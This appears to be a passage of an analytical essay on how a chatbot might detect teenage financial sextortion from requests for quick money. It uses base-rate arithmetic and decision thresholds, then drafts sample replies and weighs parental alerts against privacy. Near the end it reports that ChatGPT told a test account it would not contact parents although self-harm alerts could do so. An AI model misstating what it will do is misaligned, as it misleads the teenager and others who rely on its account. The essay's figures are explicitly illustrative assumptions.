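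The base rate is the least certain input, but existing figures allow a rough check. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025. Thorn's *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 US minors, found that 15 percent of those who had experienced an online sexual interaction sought advice from an AI tool. If the same share of reported victims asked an assistant about money, they would send about 20 requests a day. That would be 1 in 500 if teenagers sent about 10,000 requests for fast money a day, and 1 in 5,000 if they sent about 100,000.

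Either total is believable, since two-thirds of the minors in that survey used chatbots. The figure of 20 is no more certain. It could be far too low, because many victims never appear in a report. But it could also be too high, because the 15 percent covers advice of any kind after many kinds of sexual interaction, not only extortion, and few of those minors may have asked how to raise money. The true base rate could easily be ten times higher or lower than 1 in 500.

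### What happens over 100,000 requests

A company that runs an assistant has to choose a rule that will apply to millions of conversations. Suppose a rule flags 60 percent of victims and 2 percent of everyone else. If 1 in 500 requests comes from a victim, 100,000 requests would produce these results.

| | From victims | From others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 1,996 | 2,116 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 97,804 | 97,884 |
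| Total | 200 | 99,800 | 100,000 |

The rule identifies 120 victims and misses 80. It also raises 1,996 false alarms, so only 5.7 percent of the suspicions, about one in 18, are right.

This is the base rate problem: ordinary teenagers so outnumber victims that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct suspicions, however high the success rate among victims. Among emergency patients with physical problems, the ASQ had a higher false alarm rate (about 6 percent), yet 39 percent of its positive results were right. This was mainly because about 4 percent of those patients were at risk, 20 times the share assumed here.

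Overall accuracy is a misleading measure of this rule. The rule classifies 97.9 percent of requests correctly, but a rule that never suspected anyone would classify 99.8 percent correctly and find no victims. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025), which tested software that detects mental health crises in text, projects how the share of alarms that are correct changes with how common crisis messages are. A test of any rule for detecting hidden sextortion should include the same projection.

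If the base rate were 1 in 5,000, the rule would find 12 victims and still raise about 2,000 false alarms, so only one suspicion in 168 would be right.

Catching more victims usually means raising more false alarms for each victim found. A looser version of the rule might catch 80 percent of victims but wrongly flag 6 percent of others. At the original base rate, it would find 40 more victims and raise 3,992 more false alarms, about 100 for each additional victim. The stricter rule raised about 17 for each victim it found. Whether either ratio is acceptable depends on what the assistant does next, since a sentence about where to get help would do much less harm to a wrongly flagged teenager than a message to his parents.

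The number of requests can also differ from the number of teenagers, because one teenager may send several. Repeated requests give the assistant more than one chance to notice a victim, but they may also lead to several false alarms about a teenager who is always short of money.

### Why signs overlap

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, a condition called conditional independence. For example, victims who mention a deadline must be no more likely than other victims to want secrecy, and the same must be true among teenagers who are not victims. This condition probably does not hold here.

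A boy who has dented his mother's car may want money to repair it before she gets home. He has a deadline because he is hiding the damage. If many ordinary requests with deadlines come from teenagers like him, secrecy may be as common in those requests as in victims' requests with deadlines. The ratio for secrecy would then be 1 instead of 3, and the probability that request C comes from a victim would fall from 37.5 to 16.7 percent.

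The same difficulty arises in medical diagnosis. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a patient with a painful, swollen and red knee. All three symptoms can come from one inflammation, so a program that treats them as three separate clues will overestimate the probability of a diagnosis. It should count only the information each symptom adds to the others.

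*Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report evidence of fake honey, shows how quickly the error can grow. Three findings with a ratio of 5 each combine to 125 if they are independent. If two of them are strongly correlated, the paper suggests counting only one of the two, which gives 25. For request B, this cautious approach means counting the deadline and ignoring the secrecy.

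Multiplying the weights of separate signs can also understate the evidence when the signs are related. For example, a question about blocking someone and a request for $100 tonight may occur together much less often among ordinary teenagers than their separate rates would suggest. If so, the combination deserves more weight than the product of the two signs' weights.

### Why a fixed list would go out of date

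A likelihood ratio depends on how extortioners and teenagers behave at the time. Suppose extortioners start asking for cryptocurrency instead of gift cards, and the share of victims who ask about sending a code falls from 20 to 4 percent. If 1 percent of other teenagers still ask, the ratio drops from 20 to 4, and the probability that request C involves sextortion falls to 10.7 percent. The ratio would also drop if a popular new game led many more teenagers to trade gift card codes.

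Such changes have occurred in Thorn's hotline reports, where gift cards and Cash App slowly became more common relative to other payment methods between late 2021 and August 2023. Extortioners also take advantage of new social media features. The Daily Sitka Sentinel reports that Canada's hotline received sharply more reports of financial sextortion on TikTok after the app let users exchange images in direct messages in 2025. A list that gave extra weight to the apps most common in older reports would have given TikTok too little.

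Extortioners' tactics also vary. Thorn found that reports linked to Ivory Coast were more likely than others to include threats of jail and demands for constant contact. Of all the sextortion reports with chat logs, 36 percent contained languages other than English, so even an up-to-date list of English phrases would miss many victims.

The more reliable signs are those an extortioner can't easily remove. He can change the payment method or dictate a cover story, but he still needs the victim to pay somebody, usually quickly.

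### How much one answer can change

Suppose the assistant responds to request B by asking whether anyone is pressuring the teenager for the money or threatening to share a picture of him, real or fake. Assume that 40 percent of victims say yes, compared with 0.1 percent of others, who might be joking. A yes is then 400 times as likely from a victim as from someone else, and it raises the probability of extortion from 2.9 to 92.3 percent. Even if 1 percent of the others say yes, the probability rises to 54.6 percent. The question about the gift card code raised it to only 37.5 percent.

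An answer of no changes the probability much less than a yes does. If 60 percent of victims deny being threatened and 99.9 percent of others truthfully say no, the likelihood ratio is about 0.6, and the probability that the teenager is a victim falls only from 2.9 to 1.8 percent. That drop is little reason to withhold safety information, even though more than 98 percent of those who say no are telling the truth.

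A plain answer is also easier for an assistant to recognize. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI used in caregiving, tested four models on open statements of a crisis and on indirect hints. The models detected an average of 36.9 percent of the open statements and 13.8 percent of the hints. All four did worse on hints, and the best model detected 58.3 percent of open statements and 31.2 percent of hints. Newer models may do much better on both, and a caregiver's crisis differs from a teenager's extortion.

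### What data would replace the assumptions

Only AI companies can measure the base rate directly, because they have the requests. They could draw a random sample of teenagers' questions about fast money and have trained reviewers read the conversations, including what the teenager wrote later. This would need strict privacy rules, since most of the conversations would not involve extortion.

The sample would also have to be large. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 real conversations about mental health, clinicians reviewed a random sample of 600 to estimate how many cases of risk the safety system might have missed. Under the "rule of three", which the study used, if reviewers find no cases in a sample of *n*, the true rate is below 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. For 600 conversations the limit is 0.5 percent, above the 0.2 percent base rate assumed here. To show that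 victims send fewer than 1 in 5,000 requests, reviewers would have to read 15,000 requests and find none from victims.

Even then, their count would be a minimum, because they could not recognize a victim who never mentioned the threat.

NCMEC and Thorn are better placed to study the victims' half of each ratio. They could ask victims, once they are safe, whether they turned to an AI assistant and what they wrote. Thorn shares on request the definitions it used to code the hotline reports, so another team could apply the same categories to the victims' answers. For the other half, a survey could ask ordinary teenagers when they last needed money in a hurry, what it was for and whether they hid it from their parents. This would be much cheaper than reviewing private conversations, and it would test the assumption that secrecy and a deadline together are stronger evidence of sextortion than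 a deadline alone.

Banks and FinCEN have a different kind of record: reports of suspected sextortion. Since September 2025, FinCEN has asked financial institutions to include a key term in these reports, which makes them easy to find. Institutions must keep copies of the reports and supporting documents for five years. Researchers with access could compare how often each red flag appears in the reported accounts and in other accounts held by customers of the same age. But the key term marks a bank's suspicion, not a confirmed crime, and banks may never report small payments. The records also don't include questions asked of an assistant.

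With enough confirmed cases, researchers could check how much the signs overlap instead of guessing. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* describes a way to test whether several diagnostic results are independent when each patient's true condition is known. Applying it to sextortion would require linking requests to confirmed outcomes, which no organization seems to be doing. AI companies seldom learn which of the teenagers making requests were being extorted, and hotlines don't know what victims asked an assistant. A hotline could invite victims to share their conversation with the assistant once the immediate danger has passed.

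## What a wrong guess costs and how to raise the possibility

How sure an assistant needs to be that a boy is being extorted depends on what it does next. A 3 percent chance is far too low to justify waking his parents, but it may be high enough to justify asking him a question.

### What a false alarm costs

A 15-year-old who wants a concert ticket may be embarrassed if an assistant asks whether someone is blackmailing him. If the question mentions nude pictures, he may think the assistant is accusing him of sending one. A 13-year-old who has never heard of such threats might start to worry about a harmless online friend.

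A boy who just wants a ticket also leaves without an answer if the assistant responds only with a question. He can probably find the answer elsewhere, but next time he may leave out his age or his reasons. This loss of trust could be the greatest harm of a needless question, because he could become a sextortion victim a couple of months later.

A mistaken alert to a parent does more damage. Alerts from school monitoring software have brought police to students' homes and exposed their secrets, and nobody could undo either. Even after a mild alert, a mother would know that her son was secretly trying to raise money, which might have been for her birthday present.

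### What silence costs

If the assistant misses a case of sextortion, the victim may pay, receive another demand and pay again. Some minors steal from relatives to pay. Victims also give in to other demands. In Thorn's survey, which covered every kind of sextortion, 18 percent sent more sexual images of themselves, and 10 percent met the extortioner offline for sexual activity. Another 10 percent sent images of somebody else, so a missed case can create a second victim.

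About one in seven victims in the survey harmed themselves, and LGBTQ+ victims were three times as likely as others to do so. Few hotline reports describe the effect on the victim, but Thorn found that one in six of those that do mention thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The share among all victims may be lower, because people are more likely to describe an effect when it is severe.

Thorn concludes that extortioners use deadlines and demands for constant contact partly to keep victims from seeking help. An assistant that only lists ten ways to make $200 leaves the victim isolated and may strengthen their belief that paying is the only way out.

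Known deaths are rare compared with the tens of thousands of reports a year, but they are the main reason for an assistant to accept asking many awkward questions for each victim it reaches. Asking will not save every victim, because some will deny the threat and others will already have told someone.

### How sure an assistant needs to be

Doctors face a similar choice when they have to decide whether to treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without further tests above the higher one. An assistant can test by asking the teenager, which has little downside.

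Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the basic formula for acting without a further test. It is equivalent to:

threshold = cost of acting wrongly ÷ (benefit of acting rightly + cost of acting wrongly)

The benefit is how much better off a victim is if the assistant acts than if it does not. The harm is how much worse off acting leaves a teenager who is not a victim. At the threshold, the expected benefit equals the expected harm.

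If a gentle question does 50 times as much good for a victim as it does harm to someone who isn't one, asking is justified when the chance that the request comes from a victim is above 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. In the earlier calculation, that chance was 0.2 percent for request A, which asked for quick ways to earn money, and 2.9 percent for request B, which asked for $200 by tonight without the parents knowing. The question is therefore justified for B but not for A.

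Suppose a correct parental alert does only twice as much good as a wrong one does harm. The threshold for alerting then rises to 33 percent. Request C, which adds a question about sending someone a photo of a gift card code, passes at 37.5 percent, but overlapping signs or a lower base rate could each put it well below the threshold.

These weights are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Readers who distrust them can instead decide how many needless questions or alerts they would accept to reach one victim. Acting on every request like A would produce 499 false alarms per victim, compared with about 33 for B and fewer than two for C.

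The case for asking about request B is fairly weak. If the question helps victims half as much as assumed, or if someone considers a needless question twice as harmful, the threshold rises to 3.8 percent and B no longer meets it. Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that a threshold depends on the decision-maker's values, so a company should publish the weights it uses and let teenagers and parents dispute them.

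The company can also use the formula to decide whether to loosen its rule to find more victims. In the earlier calculation, the stricter rule raised about 17 false alarms for each victim it found, and the looser rule raised about 100 for each additional victim. If helping one victim justifies 50 needless questions but no more, the company should keep the stricter rule.

A teenager who mentions wanting to die needs crisis help at once, even if extortion seems unlikely, because the danger is the same if the cause is a breakup.

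### Five ways to respond

The table applies the formula to five responses. All the ratios are illustrative, and the last three columns use the original probabilities.

| Response | Benefit compared with cost | Threshold | Request A (0.2%) | Request B (2.9%) | Request C (37.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | None | None | Acceptable, but misses every silent victim | Too little | Much too little |
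| Answer and add information for everyone | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a question |
| Ask whether anyone is pressing for the money | 50 to 1 | 2% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Say that this looks like sextortion | 10 to 1 | 9% | No | No | Yes, but asking first is better |
| Alert a parent | 2 to 1 | 33% | No | No | Only on favorable assumptions |

Information for everyone is the best choice for request A because it requires no guess about the person. One sentence is enough: "If anyone is ever pressuring you for money, you can get help before you pay." The subject of the request is reason enough to add this sentence, and the assistant should not say that everyone sees it unless that is true. The assistant should not repeat it in every reply, since people seem to stop noticing repeated warnings.

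Unlike a question about sextortion alone, an open question about pressure lets a teenager say yes if the trouble is bullying, a drug debt or another scam. It also lets a teenager who is facing sextortion say yes without mentioning a picture in his first answer.

Telling a teenager that his request "looks like sextortion" is risky because it presents a guess as a finding, and many boys do not know the word. A victim can more easily understand a plain description, such as "someone is threatening to share a picture of you." The assistant can introduce the word later, when it helps him search for advice or explain the problem to an adult.

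### A reply to request B

This reply answers the question first, because nothing in the answer commits the teenager to paying anyone:

> You could sell something to a friend, ask a relative for an advance, or offer to do a job for a neighbor. If you owe someone the money, you could ask for a few more days. Is anyone pressuring you to pay? You don't have to tell me. If someone is threatening you, or says they'll share a picture of you, real or fake, it's not your fault, and it's best not to pay yet. In the US you can call 1-800-THE-LOST for help, even if you can't talk to your parents.

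Suggesting that the teenager ask for more time is useful if they are an ordinary borrower, and it could also reveal extortion. A friend with a broken phone may well agree to wait. If the teenager writes back that the other person refused and started a countdown, the assistant has stronger reason to suspect extortion.

The reply includes the words "it's not your fault" because, according to NCMEC, some victims stay silent out of guilt and an expectation of blame. Others fear that nobody will believe them, and boys may feel more embarrassed. The reply therefore does not include a question about whether the teenager sent a picture.

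### A reply to request C

Here the safety message comes first, because the next step could be irreversible:

> I'd wait before sending that code, because anyone who has it can spend the card and you probably won't get the money back. Did someone tell you to buy the card, or is someone pushing you to send the code? If they're threatening to share a picture of you, real or fake, I'd advise against sending it, because paying rarely makes them stop. It's not your fault, and I can help you work out what to do. If the card is a present for someone you know, I can help you send it.

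Both replies are short because long answers can be hard to follow. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, showed chatbot answers to 114 people whose partners had abused them through technology, and some called the answers "overwhelmingly long" or hard to follow. A 15-year-old facing a blackmailer's deadline has even less time to read.

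### Whether to help with the payment in the meantime

For request B, the assistant should help without waiting for an answer to its question. Nearly all such requests probably come from teenagers with ordinary reasons, who deserve an answer. Earning money also takes time, so a victim has a chance to read the second paragraph and reply.

For request C, the assistant should hold back instructions for one message and ask a question first. This delays an innocent teenager by perhaps half a minute, while a victim may still have a card with money on it. The delay gives the victim a chance to pause and answer the question, though it is a weak barrier because anyone with a phone can photograph a code. A flat refusal would lose that benefit, since the victim would have no reason to stay in the conversation.

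Once a teenager confirms the threat, the assistant should stop helping to raise or send the money and explain why. It should not scold him if he has already paid or decides to pay anyway, because he should still feel able to come back when the next demand arrives.

### If the teenager says yes, says no or doesn't answer

A yes to the question in request C would raise the probability of extortion from 37.5 to 99.6 percent on the earlier assumptions. The assistant can then stop estimating and start helping:

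> I'm glad you told me. This is a crime, and it's not your fault, even if you sent a picture. Don't send money or more pictures, and don't reply to them. Screenshot their messages and profile, then block them if you only know them online. Don't delete your account or the chat. Tell an adult you trust tonight. It doesn't have to be a parent, and I can help you write the first message. In the US you can also call 1-800-THE-LOST or email gethelp@ncmec.org. Are you having any thoughts of hurting yourself? If you are, call or text 988 right now.

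The last question is direct because most of the children known to have died had no known history of suicidal thoughts, so a calm message doesn't mean a teenager is safe. The clinical studies give little reason to fear that asking about suicide will give a teenager the idea. The assistant should not ask to see the picture.

If the teenager says no to the question in request B, the assistant can thank him and carry on with the money question. In request C, a no lowers the probability only to about 26.5 percent. The assistant should still accept the answer, but it can add advice that suits both an honest teenager and one who is covering for an extortioner:

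> No problem. I'd call your cousin before you send the code, to check it's really them. People sometimes take over accounts and pretend to be someone you know. If anyone pressures you to send a card, you can stop and ask for help, even if you've already sent one.

The advice to call is sound for any gift card, because FinCEN reports that some extortioners hack real accounts to impersonate people their victims know.

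Some teenagers will ignore the question and ask again about the card, and others will leave. They may be afraid, annoyed or distracted by a friend's call, so the assistant should treat the probability of sextortion as roughly unchanged. It can answer an ordinary follow-up without repeating the question. But if a teenager returns an hour later because the other person wants another $80, the assistant should ask again, because the new demand is further evidence.

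### What a victim needs to hear

Organizations that help victims largely agree on what to tell them. Meta's *Stop sextortion*, a guide for teenagers, tells them to stop responding and get help instead of paying. *I Am a Victim of Sextortion, What Can I Do?*, a sheet from the US Justice Department's juvenile justice office (OJJDP), first tells victims that it is not their fault.

| Advice | Who gives it | Where it needs care |
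|---|---|---|
| Don't pay | FinCEN, Love146 and Thorn | A victim who has already paid can still stop |
| Stop replying | Love146 and Meta | A victim may have to see the extortioner at school the next day |
| Save the messages and profile, then block | FinCEN and NCMEC | Blocking may provoke someone the victim knows offline |
| Tell a trusted adult | FinCEN and Love146 | A parent may not be the safest choice |
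| Report the account and the crime | FinCEN and NCMEC | The right hotline depends on the country |
| Use Take It Down | Love146 and OJJDP | It cannot erase a copy on the extortioner's phone |
| Get crisis help | Love146 and OJJDP | This comes first if the victim mentions suicide |

The main difference is that FinCEN tells victims not to send any money, while NCMEC advises them to get help before deciding whether to pay. NCMEC's wording is gentler on a boy who has already paid or feels he has no choice, and the sample reply follows it with "don't pay yet." FinCEN's firmer advice is clearer, and the evidence supports it, because further demands so often follow a payment. An assistant can combine the two by asking the victim to wait and explaining that paying rarely helps.

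Advice about blocking depends on who the extortioner is. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) tested search results, Reddit threads and chatbots with 2,797 questions from a forum about stalking. Of the sampled chatbot responses that people checked for accuracy, 19.6 percent contained damaging guidance. Blocking can alert an abuser, destroy evidence or lead to worse abuse. The study was about stalking, but the same warning applies to a girl whose ex-boyfriend demands money. In Thorn's survey, extortioners whom the victim knew offline were also about four times as likely to carry out a threat. The girl should plan with an adult or a hotline before she blocks him.

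FinCEN's list of advice for victims includes putting the phone in airplane mode until police can examine it, but this is a poor fit for a first reply. It may preserve evidence and stop the threats from arriving, but a boy alone in his bedroom would also cut himself off from the hotline, the crisis line and the assistant, so he should reach somebody first.

Take It Down may frighten a teenager who thinks he has to upload the picture. Love146 explains that victims can stay anonymous and do not have to send the image to anyone. An assistant can also correct some of the extortioner's claims. Thorn found that leaked images usually went to friends and family, not to the huge audience that extortioners threaten. A victim may still find that dreadful, so the assistant should not present it as good news, but a smaller audience leaves a better chance of limiting the spread.

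A reply should give only one or two contacts. In the US, NCMEC's hotline and 988 are enough to begin with, and the Crisis Text Line at 741741 suits someone who cannot talk aloud. Victims can report the crime to the FBI at 1-800-CALL-FBI once they have support. In Canada, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs Cybertip.ca, the national reporting line, and the centre's *Statistics* page also lists NeedHelpNow.ca among its programs. Children in the UK can contact Childline. An assistant should find out which country the teenager is in and look up the current contact, because a victim who calls a number that no longer works may not try another.

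### The dispute over parents and privacy

Child safety groups want adults to notice sextortion early. According to the Daily Sitka Sentinel, NCMEC argues that the spread of end-to-end encryption has made abuse harder to detect and contributed to a 19 percent fall in reports in 2024. Meta replies that it waited to encrypt Messenger by default until it had safety features that work with encryption. FRONTLINE concludes that some privacy measures have made teenagers more vulnerable.

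The best argument for parental alerts is that some victims have very little time. Jordan DeMay's family was asleep upstairs while he negotiated alone. An alert might have woken someone who could have sat with him, which a hotline can't do.

Digital rights and privacy groups, including the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Future of Privacy Forum, have warned about the effects of monitoring in schools. Their concerns also apply to chatbots, since victims who expect an assistant to report them may leave out the threat. Companies' promises about stored conversations may also not last. Brinsa's blog post *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* describes a $10 million bid for the chatbot app Character.AI that includes its users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those histories without asking the users again.

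Some homes are also unsafe. In Thorn's survey, 6 percent of victims who knew the extortioner offline said it was a family member, which is roughly 2 percent of all victims. Parents who would hit a child, or throw a son out for being gay, are probably more common than parents who extort their children. An alert could do a victim in such a home more harm than good, and if it would, even certainty of extortion would not justify it. The assistant usually cannot tell whether a teenager's home is safe.

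The two sides are closer on prevention, partly because privacy from strangers protects children. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection wants minors' social media accounts to be private by default, since extortioners use visible friend lists to make their threats credible. NCMEC released a discussion guide in September 2026 to help parents talk with their children about sextortion. A boy who already knows how his father would react has less reason to hide a threat, and the father does not need to read his messages. OpenAI likewise asks for both safety policies for minors and age checks that preserve privacy in *A European Youth Safety Blueprint for AI Chatbots*, but such general principles do not settle when to contact a parent.

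The hardest case is a boy who confirms the threat, shows no sign of suicidal thoughts and refuses to tell anyone. Supporters of alerts can point out that other boys died within hours without seeming at risk. Opponents can answer that he might close the chat as soon as he learned of the alert, and lose the only help he had accepted. No study has compared the two outcomes.

The assistant should ask the teenager which adult he would feel safe telling, help him find the words and keep offering the hotline until an adult knows. A service should alert a parent against his wishes only when his life seems to be in danger, and it should explain that exception before he confides in it. ChatGPT's current alerts are close to this rule because they cover self-harm but not extortion. However, ChatGPT told a test account that it would not contact the parents, which was not fully honest because a self-harm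 alert could do so.

### The objection that motives are none of the assistant's business

Some people will object that an assistant should judge only the request and not guess at the motive. Buying a gift card is legal, and a teenager can look up how to do it on a search engine without giving a reason. On this view, guesses about motives are usually wrong, and they may most affect teenagers who write in an unusual way or send money to relatives abroad.

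The objection is strong against refusals and parental alerts, which impose something on a teenager because of a suspicion. It is much weaker against a question he can ignore, since he is not suspected of doing anything wrong and the assistant still answers him. A pharmacist asks what a painkiller is for because the right advice depends on the reason, and the same is true of a request for fast money. Getting $200 solves a boy's problem if he needs it for a ticket, but probably not if he needs it to pay an extortioner.

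Someone who still rejects any guess about motives can accept giving the same information about sextortion to every teenager who asks about fast money. A victim can use it without explaining himself.
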